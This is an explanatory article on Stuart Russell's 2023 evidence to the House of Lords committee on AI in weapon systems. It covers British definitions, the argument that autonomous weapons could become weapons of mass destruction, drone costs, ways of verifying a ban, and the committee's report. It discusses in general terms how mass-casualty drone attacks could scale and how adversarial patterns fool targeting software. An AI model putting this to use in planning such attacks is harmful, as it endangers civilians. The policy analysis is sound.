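# Stuart Russell's evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems

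## What was the inquiry, and what did Russell say was wrong with British policy?

On 15 June 2023, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, gave evidence to a committee studying artificial intelligence in weapons for the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. He said that he and many other leading AI researchers saw no good case for autonomous weapons designed to kill people, because they could become cheap weapons of mass destruction that spread easily. He also said that British policy on autonomous weapons did not make sense. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024.

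### The weapons, the law and the Geneva talks

Most people in the debate use "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sensors gather information, software checks it against a stored description of a target, and the weapon applies force if the two match. This process does not require much intelligence. At the first evidence session of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, the International Committee of the Red Cross offered a similar definition and accepted that it covers some old weapons, including air defence systems on warships and even the landmine, as a very rudimentary case.

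International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs how armed forces use any weapon. Attackers must distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects, a duty called distinction or discrimination. They must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and they may use only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. A weapon that nobody could use within these rules is already unlawful. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty. They have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus.

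### The committee and its witness

The Lords set up the committee in January 2023 at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired an earlier Lords inquiry into AI. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the chair, Lord Lisvane, is a former Clerk of the House of Commons with no party affiliation. The members included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton of Richmond.

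A committee of this kind can question witnesses, publish their evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot change the law or bind ministers. The government replies in writing and can reject any of the recommendations, and the House may then hold a debate. When Lord Lisvane opened the debate on this report on 19 April 2024, he moved only that the House "takes note" of it (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

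Russell had taken part in the Geneva discussions since about 2014 and had spoken there the month before the session. He and other AI researchers had signed open letters calling for a ban, the best known in 2015. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, and devoted one of the four to AI in warfare. In February 2023 he attended an intergovernmental conference on military AI in The Hague, where Zeta Alpha recorded an interview with him, *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*.

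Russell was the only witness at the committee's ninth session, which he joined remotely. Eleven members attended. Their questions, numbered 120 to 132, covered topics from legal standards and proliferation to the culture of software companies. A separate session on nuclear weapons followed, with two other witnesses. Lord Lisvane invited Russell to correct the transcript or add to his evidence later, but no written submission from him has been found. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript published by the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, is therefore the best record of his evidence.

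### Russell's opening answer

Lord Lisvane began by asking Russell for his view of UK policy. Russell first said that he had always found the UK "a good-faith actor" in the Geneva talks, and members of its armed forces thoughtful and reluctant to let an algorithm decide to kill. He did not object to defence research as such, arguing that people whose taxes pay for someone to die in their defence can hardly claim the moral high ground by refusing to help protect that person.

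Russell then compared two official statements. In 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, had told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". At the CCW in 2021 the UK had opposed the creation and use of systems that would work "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and had said that such weapons could not satisfy the principles of IHL. Russell observed that this seemed to leave nothing to discuss, since Britain had already renounced autonomous weapons. So why did it oppose a treaty banning them?

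Russell also considered how the government might defend its policy on legal grounds. Ministers seemed to him to assume that a weapon need not be banned if it can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). But a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already illegal, so by this reasoning the world needs no new arms control treaties. This is a fair objection, since Britain has joined treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and chemical weapons and did not think the general law of war made them unnecessary. It does not prove that autonomous weapons should also be banned, which takes a separate argument about what is especially bad about them.

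Russell argued that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, British policy amounted to "military suicide", because Britain would give them up while insisting that its enemies be free to build and use them. The charge holds only if the weapons are decisive, Britain has really given them up, and a treaty would restrain the enemies in question. Russell did not defend the last condition in his opening answer, and a few minutes later he joked that North Korea had probably not decided to abide by the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyberwarfare written by independent experts for NATO. A treaty has more force than a manual, but states might ignore it too. Later in the session he gave a fuller answer, that a ban would make it hard to mass-produce such weapons unnoticed.

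Russell could make sense of the British position, which would otherwise have seemed suicidal, only by supposing that officials meant something unusual by "autonomous weapon". As he described it, the British definition covered only machines capable of "accepting higher-level intent". Any weapon that followed an identifiable set of rules was classed as "automated", including most of what other countries called autonomous. He thought this explained the reply AI researchers received in 2016 when they asked the government to consider a ban. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, told them that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and might not for many years, "if at all", and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

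Lord Lisvane asked whether Britain might be a victim of pedantry, but Russell thought the problem was practical. Under its own definition, he said, the UK was "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist". The definition also hindered negotiation. Diplomats who start from a broad definition can narrow a ban by adding conditions that a weapon must meet to be covered. If they start from a definition that no real weapon meets, they have "defined the empty set", and adding conditions cannot bring any real weapon within the ban.

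### Was that still the British definition?

Russell spoke of the definition in the present tense. It appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (August 2017), a manual of military doctrine. The manual defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. Russell exaggerated slightly when he said that a weapon was autonomous only if its internal workings were "mysterious", since the ministry expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable even where individual actions were not. He was right about the manual's main point. It says that fully autonomous weapons were "not likely to be" in existence "for many years, if at all", nearly the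 same words Fallon had used the year before. It also warns staff that manufacturers often call a system autonomous when the British military would call it automated, and stresses that the choice of terms matters because UK policy on autonomous weapons and the UK's reading of international law are tied to it.

The distinction affected how the ministry classified the Phalanx gun, which protects Royal Navy ships against missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun can detect, track and fire on missiles without immediate human supervision, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition. But the ministry listed it as automated in the 2017 manual, as Tom Watts pointed out to the committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

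An earlier Lords committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, had made the same complaint in April 2018. It recommended that the government adopt a definition the same as, or similar to, the one "used by the rest of the world". In a passage quoted by Army Technology, it warned that without an agreed definition the country could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". Ministers did not act on the advice. They replied, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the experts in Geneva had not yet agreed on a definition.

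By the time Russell spoke in June, however, the ministry had dropped the wording by withdrawing the 2017 manual, and nobody corrected him. The manual's official web page, UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), directs readers to a newer publication on air power. The withdrawal came no later than 10 April 2023, when Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, described the manual as "now withdrawn" in evidence to the same committee.

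The replacement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (September 2022), was in force on the day of the session. Its definitions omit the phrase about higher-level intent. The ministry instead adopted NATO's definitions, under which an autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", by a course of action that may be unpredictable. An automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable result. A machine no longer has to understand what its commander wants to count as autonomous, which is a lower standard than the one Russell described.

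Russell's criticism was therefore out of date as a description of the text, but much of its substance still holds. NATO's definition still separates rule-following machines from unpredictable ones, and the Phalanx would presumably still count as automated under it. The ministry also described *fully* autonomous weapons as "systems with no human involvement at all" and stated that none exist. It is hard to see how one ever could, since someone has to build any weapon and switch it on. If Russell wanted an example of a definition that no weapon could meet, this was a better one than the one he chose. In the same passage, the ministry mistakenly used the term "fully automated" when explaining why no sensible commander would want an unpredictable weapon, though it had defined automated systems as predictable on the previous page.

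Russell also oversimplified the contrast between Britain and other countries. He told the peers that the United Nations and the United States had similar definitions of autonomous weapons, as weapons that locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention. The UN had no agreed definition. The American one, which Watts quoted to the committee, covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" and does not mention human targets. Britain was also less isolated in Geneva by this time than Russell suggested. Article 36 (2023), a British group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, told the inquiry that the UK had supported a US-led paper at the CCW that included a description of autonomous weapons systems.

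That December, the committee found that the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapon systems, even though the ministry had published NATO's definition of "autonomous". NATO's wording applies to systems of any kind, and the ministry had printed it in a manual about aircraft, so officials had no settled test for which weapons their policy covered. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers declined to adopt an operational definition. In the debate of April 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne called the NATO definition "a small step forward" but complained that it left words such as "goals", "unpredictable" and even "parameters" undefined.

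Russell assumed that Britain had renounced autonomous weapons and then had to explain why it would not sign the renunciation. A simpler explanation is that Britain had not renounced them. The policy the ministry published in June 2022 does not read like a renunciation. It required "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a peer quoting those words to ministers that September. Such weapons are autonomous in the ordinary sense, and the ministry was setting a condition on their use. In an earlier answer, also on Parallel Parliament, a minister said more plainly that the UK had no intention of developing *fully* autonomous weapons, and that "when deploying autonomous weapon systems" it would always ensure meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement.

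On this reading, the government had promised much less than Russell supposed, and opposing a ban was consistent with the promise. The charge of military suicide fails because Britain had kept the option of fielding such weapons. His suspicion that the pledges ruled out very little is better supported. By 2023, though, the vagueness came less from the word "autonomous" than from "context-appropriate". The peer who quoted the 2022 policy asked ministers how officers were supposed to tell which weapons and uses it allowed.

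## Why did Russell say these weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and how would a ban work?

Russell's main argument to the committee was about numbers, and it would apply even to weapons that worked perfectly. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have often warned instead that a machine will mistake a civilian for a soldier. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) called this focus on accidents "a strategic mistake". The objection may weaken as recognition software improves, and better accuracy does not help civilians if whoever launches the weapons means to kill them.

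### From autonomy to mass destruction

When Lord Browne asked whether armed groups might get hold of autonomous weapons, Russell replied that these weapons by definition need no human operator, so one person or a small group can launch "as many weapons as they can afford". Flying ten thousand piloted drones at once takes about ten thousand pilots, and few organisations have that many. Without pilots, only money limits the number. Computer scientists call this scalability. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell compared it to the way Google answers billions of queries a day by adding computers instead of people.

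Russell also imagined that such weapons "could cost as little as a landmine", which he priced at about £6. He expected them to spread as small arms have, and estimated that about 100 million AK-47 rifles were outside government hands. He imagined someone launching tens of thousands of the weapons, possibly millions, and compared the death toll to that of a hydrogen bomb. An attacker could also choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age. He thought the weapons would be more useful than nuclear weapons because an attacker could spare chosen people and would not leave a radioactive wasteland.

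The hydrogen bomb comparison fits only the top of that range, because tens of thousands of weapons that kill one person each cannot kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb dropped on a large city. But a weapon can cause mass destruction without killing that many. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, that armed autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction because their users can scale them past any threshold of deaths. Russell thinks the lack of a natural threshold is itself dangerous. A nuclear explosion crosses an obvious line, whereas Russell wrote that a war fought with swarms could grow "smoothly from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand casualties".

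Russell cited biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start the talks that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell used the case to argue that a strong state makes itself less safe by perfecting a cheap weapon that weak states and armed groups can copy. The analogy is imperfect because germs are slow and hard to aim, so Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted, whereas armies in Ukraine use small drones every day.

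### What would the weapons cost?

Russell offered the landmine price as a guess, and in his 2022 essay he had called cheap mass production part of a "speculative scenario". A landmine has no motors, camera or computer, so its price is a poor guide to the price of a drone. Better figures come from recent wars. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives about $500 for a small attack drone and about $500 more for a module that lets it follow a target after it loses contact with its pilot. A person normally still picks the target, so even with the module the drone is not quite an autonomous weapon. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* (2024) gives about $50,000 for a loitering munition, a small aircraft that looks for a target with sensors and destroys itself in the attack.

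| Source of the price | One weapon | 10,000 weapons | 1 million weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's landmine comparison | £6 | £60,000 | £6 million |
| Choussat, drone plus module | $1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Scientific American, loitering munition | $50,000 | $500 million | $50 billion |

At Russell's price, a rich individual could buy a million weapons. A drone with a module costs more than a hundred times as much, so a million would cost about $1 billion. Many governments could afford that, but hardly any armed groups could. A well-funded group could still buy ten thousand. The danger Russell describes is therefore still serious at the corrected price, but a state is much more likely than "a small group of people" to buy enough weapons to match a hydrogen bomb.

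Russell's comparison with the AK-47 doesn't depend on the £6 figure, because 100 million of the rifles spread even though each costs far more than that. But they spread among a vast number of separate owners. To cause mass destruction, one group would have to collect tens of thousands of weapons and launch them together, and the number of rifles in the world doesn't show that any group could do this.

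### Could an armed group do it, and would the drones get through?

In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny autonomous drones carry out massacres. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

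Two months before Russell appeared, Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer working for Fujitsu, made a similar case to the committee. He called the film "propagandistic and overblown". He said defenders could jam the drones' sensors or damage their circuits, and cited Scharre's view that chicken wire or a net would probably stop the drones in the film.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports both sides of the argument. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate, an attacker would have to buy four times as many drones for the same effect, which makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. Jammers would also work less well against autonomous weapons, because they often disrupt the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Nets do not have that weakness, but they protect only the places they cover. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of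 war at King's College London, told the committee that the arms race to watch is between weapons and the means of neutralising them. He saw it going on daily, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes either weapons or defences have won permanently.

Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, cited an attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria as an example of what armed groups can do. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would make the drones weapons of mass destruction. In RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge are more worried about autonomous weapons spreading. They consider this inevitable, and think armed groups could already build crude versions from commercial technology. They add that these weapons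 are often fragile and individually would not change much for a modern army. This only partly answers Russell, because they were assessing the danger to Western armed forces, while he was worried about civilians, who have fewer defences.

Dear expected small autonomous weapons to stay as hard for terrorists to obtain as cruise missiles or chemical weapons, while Russell expected them to spread like rifles. Russell's comparison seems closer, because the weapons cost about $1,000 each and many of their parts are sold to civilians. But no armed group has launched anything close to tens of thousands of drones at once, so Scharre's forecast about scale has held up well. When Russell and several colleagues replied to his first article, Scharre wrote that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about how institutions will react to it (excerpted by CNAS, 2018).

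Russell claimed that attackers could select victims by group. He also told the peers that day how easily people can fool image recognition software into taking a school bus for an ostrich. The two points are compatible if the attacker tolerates mistakes. A force bent on killing one ethnic group may not care that it also kills other people. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 had warned the committee a week earlier that software might mark people as combatants by skin colour, age or gender, whether by accident or by design.

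### The sole-ownership fallacy

Lord Browne had begun by asking Russell to explain a phrase often attributed to him, the "sole ownership fallacy". Russell said it was the assumption that only one's own armed forces, and perhaps those of allies, would own the new weapons. For some years this was true of the Predator, an American armed drone. He complained that newspapers still praised autonomous weapons for keeping "our soldiers out of harm's way". They do so, he said, "only if we are the only people who have those weapons", since an enemy that also had them could use them against our soldiers.

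Russell gave the example of Ukraine, where piloted drones were dropping grenades into trenches and helping artillery to find its targets. He thought drones were probably causing more deaths and injuries among soldiers than there would have been without them. Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in that war to drone strikes. This shows how dangerous drones are when both armies have them, but artillery might have killed many of the same people if neither army had used drones.

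Pointing out the fallacy is a good answer to anyone who promises that autonomous weapons will make war safer for our side, but it proves less about what Britain should do. If both sides have the weapons, the advantage cancels out, but if only the enemy has them, Britain may lose. This reasoning supports an agreement that binds both sides, but not a decision by Britain to give up the weapons on its own. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, described the same pressure to the committee as a security dilemma, and suspected it would lead states to accept lower standards for weapons than for driverless cars.

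Russell limited his claim that there was "no good case" to anti-personnel weapons. He said an autonomous submarine would not be useful for mass killing because there are hardly any civilians under the sea. Submarines and fighter aircraft raise other concerns, such as accidental escalation.

The distinction could also make a treaty easier to negotiate. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they discussed a treaty that would set a minimum size for autonomous weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles, was a precedent. Under such a treaty, major powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but feared that it would accept in principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep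 pushing against the size limit.

### The Kargu and the war in Ukraine

Russell told Lord Hamilton that fear of breaking humanitarian law had slowed the arrival of autonomous weapons, and that some of their makers had become reluctant to talk about what they sold. His example was the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone first shown in 2017. When he brought it up in Geneva in May 2023, Turkey's ambassador, who had come with a prepared statement, accused the international community of slander and denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous or that anyone had ever claimed it was. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements, which offered autonomous hits on human targets and face recognition. He told the peers he was waiting for a reply.

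The advertisements are good evidence of what the manufacturer claimed, but they cannot show what the drone does in combat, and Russell has sometimes overstated what is known about that. His 2022 essay cites a UN report for the claim that Kargus autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. But the words he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", leave open whether a pilot chose the targets, and Scientific American treats the story as a rumour. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who began campaigning for a ban before Russell did, was more careful. He told the committee that the Kargu-2 was "apparently fully autonomous", but that "we have no real evidence" for reports that Turkey had tested it.

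Outsiders can rarely check claims about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. According to CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, Ukraine had semi-autonomous attack drones in early 2023, and experts expected fully autonomous ones soon. In April 2024 Russell told Scientific American it was "pretty well accepted" that forces there had "already moved to fully autonomous weapons" because jamming was so effective. Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian commander, made a similar claim about his country's operations. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* notes that autonomy may be only an optional mode, which makes it hard to know whether a crew used it.

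According to Choussat, people still piloted most small drones in July 2026, and software took over only for the last part of the attack. He explains that software cannot yet reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. Russell's 2024 statement may have been true of some units, but it was wrong about the war as a whole.

The evidence on production supports Russell much better. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, a figure that *Autonomous Systems Wage War* takes from Reuters. The number is Putin's own and does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, but production in the millions is no longer far-fetched. The evidence is weakest for Russell's most important premise, that each weapon would not need a pilot. As long as most drones need pilots, the number of trained pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. That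 limit is less reassuring if an attacker does not mind hitting the wrong people, since the main job left for the pilot is to distinguish targets from other people.

### What would a ban control?

Russell accepted that the software would spread and thought it "probably futile" to try to contain it. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe had told the committee in April that this was a problem for arms control, because most existing controls deal with hardware such as missiles and engines. Russell proposed banning the physical weapons and concentrating on preventing mass production. Without a ban, he said, factories would make autonomous weapons in very large numbers and sell them on the international arms market, as they did with landmines before the 1997 treaty. A ban would make it hard to run a large factory undetected. Islamic State had converted civilian drones to carry weapons,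 but he did not think it could have built a factory that produced millions.

Russell added that a group converting a few drones would gain no particular advantage from autonomy, since human pilots would do better for the foreseeable future. This part of his argument is weak, because jamming is a reason to make even a single drone autonomous. Kallenborn made this point on the podcast with Russell in 2021, and Russell gave the same explanation for Ukraine ten months after the session. A ban on factories would not stop such conversions, but it might keep their number small, which is all the mass-destruction argument requires.

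Lord Lisvane pointed out that inspectors can count drones but would find autonomy harder to check, because it may be "just lines and lines of code". Russell agreed that inspecting the code would not be enough, because the owners could reprogramme every weapon once the inspectors had left. He proposed instead requiring piloted weapons to have an air gap, or physical separation, between the onboard computer and the firing circuits. Only a remote operator could then fire the weapon, and a change of software could not make it autonomous. Inspectors would also check that the number of piloted weapons roughly matched the number of piloting stations. Finally, states could watch for manufacturers diverting civilian drone parts, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention has them monitor civilian chemicals that could go into weapons.

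Kallenborn also listed air-gapped firing among the options for verification in his Modern War Institute article. He was less hopeful about inspections, and told Scientific American that a cheat could remove a few lines of code and put them back later. He suggested examining drones that armies shoot down or capture. This would suit Russell's rule, since examiners could see whether the maker had included the air gap.

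Both of Russell's checks look harder to apply now than they did in 2023. The targeting modules in use today take over when a drone loses contact with its pilot. On a strict reading of his rule, a drone that had lost contact could not fire, even if a person had already chosen the target, so armies would have to give up one of their best defences against jamming. Comparing the number of drones with the number of stations is also a rough test when drones are disposable. One pilot can use up many drones a year, so an army that followed the rules would still own far more drones than stations. Since Russia already makes millions of drones, a very large drone factory is no longer suspicious in itself.

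Payne described himself to the committee as "a slight arms control sceptic" on AI. He argued that developing AI takes only computers and scientists, which inspectors would struggle to monitor, and that states have "a huge incentive to cheat" if they expect a profound military advantage. The first point does little to weaken Russell's case, because he had already given up on controlling software. The second is a serious objection, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Russell's best reply is that a small hidden stock of drones, unlike a small stock of germs, could not cause mass destruction. A cheating state would need to hide a great many drones, or disguise autonomous drones as ones the treaty allowed.

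Some states would not sign a ban. When the committee asked Freedman about arms control, he pointed to the number of mines being laid in Ukraine despite the enthusiasm for getting rid of them. India, Israel and Russia said in Geneva in 2023 that they would not agree to a legal instrument, according to O'Neill and colleagues, who thought an outright ban unlikely but rules on particular uses plausible. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) goes further, arguing that the time to discuss full bans "seems increasingly in the past" because the major powers have committed themselves to the weapons.

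Lord Hamilton had asked Moyes whether he would still ban a gun that automatically killed invading troops on the Korean border if North Korea built the same gun. Moyes said he thought he would, because it is dehumanising for machines to process people for death. Russell could not rely on that answer, because he had told the peers that his core argument was "not an ethical issue" but a matter of common sense. He needed to show that Britain would be safer inside a treaty that some of its enemies ignored. A ban could make Britain safer from armed groups by shrinking the market they buy from, but it would offer much less protection from a hostile state with its own factories.

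## What did the committee's report take from his evidence?

*Proceed with Caution* told the government to avoid a "sole-ownership fallacy", a phrase that almost certainly came from Russell, who had explained the mistake to Lord Browne. Most of the report's other conclusions on subjects he raised only resemble his evidence, and other witnesses had made similar points. The committee did not adopt his main proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

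This comparison uses the report's numbered conclusions and recommendations, which the UK Ministry of Defence reprinted in its February 2024 reply. It does not cover the report's footnotes, where a committee usually credits its witnesses. None of the conclusions compared here contains a witness's name, so Russell's absence from them does not mean the committee ignored him.

### The borrowed phrase

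The phrase appears in quotation marks in paragraph 123, where the committee complained that Britain was doing too little to protect its systems from attack or to find ways to counter an enemy's autonomous weapons. It told ministers to recognise the risk such weapons posed "to our own side" and to make British systems as resilient as possible.

Russell had used the idea that enemies would also have the weapons as one step in his case for not building them. The committee accepted the idea but took it as a reason to prepare. The better response depends on whether a treaty could keep the weapons from enemies, and Russell had not shown that it could.

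Another remark in paragraph 123 also resembles Russell's evidence, though less closely. The committee said that deploying a system "without challenge" is quite different from coping with enemy action. Russell had given examples of such action. He said that if he knew how a weapon recognised tanks, he could print a pattern on a tank that made the weapon see an ostrich or a penguin, or print patterns on lampposts so that the weapon attacked those instead. Armies would therefore badly want copies of each other's recognition software. The committee included none of this detail in the paragraph, and any experienced officer could have made the general point.

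### The two definitions

The committee wanted the government to adopt two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous system has varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions, such as identifying or engaging a target. The committee thought both definitions were necessary because a weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others.

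Russell had criticised a British definition that required too much of a machine. The committee's version requires much less, since a weapon can meet it without understanding anything. But the wording probably came from the almost identical American definition, which Watts had quoted to the committee. The American software company Palantir also recommended that definition in its submission, while warning that it seemed to leave out semi-autonomous weapons, which the committee's second definition covers. Russell's own summary of the American position referred to "human targets", a restriction that the committee left out, so the committee's wording is closer to Palantir's submission than to Russell's evidence.

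The committee's reasons are closer to his. It said that without a definition Britain would struggle to make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. Russell had made the point about talks, and Lord Browne cited him on it when the House debated the report, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. So at least one member connected the recommendation with Russell, although the 2018 Lords committee had made much the same complaint five years before he gave evidence.

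The ministry had argued against adopting a definition, writing to the committee that an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated" and might hinder negotiations. In *Aspiration vs reality* (House of Lords, 2023), a short summary published with the report, the committee replied that a "future-proofed" definition was possible and that other states had written flexible ones.

At the committee's first session, Noam Lubell, a law professor, doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons without including systems that armed forces have used for decades. The committee's wording has this problem too, because whether the Navy's Phalanx gun is "fully" autonomous in its automatic mode depends on whether shooting down a missile counts as lethal force.

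### Armed groups

The committee warned in paragraph 134 that armed groups could build autonomous weapons from civilian drones and open-source software. Russell had told Lord Triesman that suitable software had been public for quite a few years. He thought it much easier to write than software for a self-driving car, which needs "eight 9s of reliability" (99.999999%). A weapon typically needs only one 9 (90%), "if that". He concluded that software would not hold an armed group back, but that a shortage of drones might.

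The committee's concern was less like Russell's than it appears. It worried about groups that convert civilian products, a danger Russell had played down because he was more afraid of weapons made in factories. Since jamming disrupts piloted drones, the committee may have been right to worry about these conversions.

In the report's next paragraph, the committee asked the government to commit itself to "deterrence by denial", which means persuading attackers that they will fail, and to methods of limiting the spread of "the precursors" of autonomous weapons. Russell had spoken of preventing the diversion of "civilian precursor products". The committee may have picked up the word from him, since a precursor is normally a chemical ingredient and the word is slightly odd for a drone motor. But it is also standard in arms control, and a committee that included a former defence secretary hardly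 needed Russell to supply it.

Whatever its source, the recommendation shows that the committee did not rely on Keith Dear's forecast that terrorists would struggle to obtain such weapons.

### Testing and the law

Baroness Hodgson had asked Russell which international standards would ensure that autonomous weapons complied with IHL. He said he had seen little discussion of the question. The United States had issued a political declaration on military AI that February, but he found almost all of its requirements so general that they applied "equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches".

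Russell thought that discrimination was the easiest legal requirement to test, because developers already test whether software can tell one kind of object from another. But the software can be fooled by adversarial objects, which someone has altered in ways that a person would hardly notice. Researchers had made software identify a 60-mile-an-hour sign as a stop sign, and a plastic turtle as a rifle. A high score on a large set of ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence of how the software will treat a picture that an enemy has made to defeat it.

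Proportionality and necessity are harder still, because they depend on the wider military situation. Destroying a bridge with a few civilians on it may be proportionate on the morning when enemy reserves are due to cross, but disproportionate a week later, when the reserves have gone elsewhere. The view from the drone's camera could be identical on both days. A laboratory test would therefore have to reproduce the state of the war as well as the view of the bridge, and Russell was not sure how anyone could design tests that represented the full range of cases.

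His best suggestion was very large and realistic simulation with "red teaming", in which people try to put the system into situations it will misjudge. He also thought NATO should develop common standards, because it made no sense to him for each member to write its own. The drafters would need to include both AI experts and people who had made such decisions in war.

Poor testing could also change a commander's legal position. Lord Hamilton asked about a drone strike on a wedding in Afghanistan that had led to no prosecutions. Russell presumed that the commander had acted in good faith and made a mistake. He argued that a commander who launches a weapon known to be bad at telling civilians from soldiers has no such defence, because the decision to use an indiscriminate weapon is deliberate.

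In paragraphs 181 to 183, the committee said it had "heard significant concerns" about whether armed forces could use AI in targeting and comply with IHL. It said the government must show that its weapons would be under enough human control to comply. The government must also show Parliament that it had an effective system of Article 36 reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that many states must carry out under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The committee was particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after deployment, and wanted to know how much change would trigger a new review.

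Russell's evidence resembles these paragraphs, but so does much of the other evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, lawyers and software engineers told the committee at another session that AI could not understand the complex context of combat. Russell had said little about weapons that keep learning. His closest remark was about civilian systems, which can change the behaviour of the people around them and so change the data they learn from. He compared this to a bank that tests a loan carefully, puts it on the market and finds that the people who apply are quite different from those in its test data.

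None of the three paragraphs mentions simulation, red teams or NATO. Elsewhere, as Lord Lisvane reminded the House in 2024, the committee did ask for standards covering data quality, how people and machines work together, and the transparency and resilience of the weapons. In the same debate the Earl of Erroll cited a conclusion that mentions testing AI "against all possible scenarios". Russell's evidence suggests that nobody could do this, since he did not know how to produce even a representative sample of scenarios.

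### Software companies and their staff

The Bishop of Coventry asked how far the committee could trust private industry to help make weapons safer. Russell replied that software companies have useful experience, much of it from watching their own systems go wrong, but that their ethos of "move fast and break stuff" is unsuited to weapons. He quoted a colleague's description of young men drinking Red Bull late into the night and releasing the result to billions of people the next day. He called the defence industry "slow, bureaucratic and careful", largely as praise. IBM had kept its American defence contracts in a separate division for many years because the work needed such a different culture. He was embarrassed that computer science courses, especially in the United States, do not systematically teach students how to make sure an algorithm is correct.

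The committee was more critical of bureaucracy. Lord Lisvane told the House that the committee had heard the ministry's procurement was "overly bureaucratic" and lacked capability in software and data. The two complaints are compatible, because a ministry can buy software quickly and still test it slowly. But a ministry under pressure to speed up may buy from the companies whose habits worried Russell, and it would then need people who can judge what it is buying.

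When Lord Clement-Jones asked about the culture of the industry, Russell said that the "biggest practical problem" for a government developing autonomous weapons was that the most talented AI researchers would not work on them. He said they objected to writing algorithms that can decide to kill people, not to all defence work. He added that civilian salaries were far higher and that most computer scientists found the procedures of defence work alien. He was speaking mainly about the United States, and acknowledged the common argument that China does not face the same restrictions.

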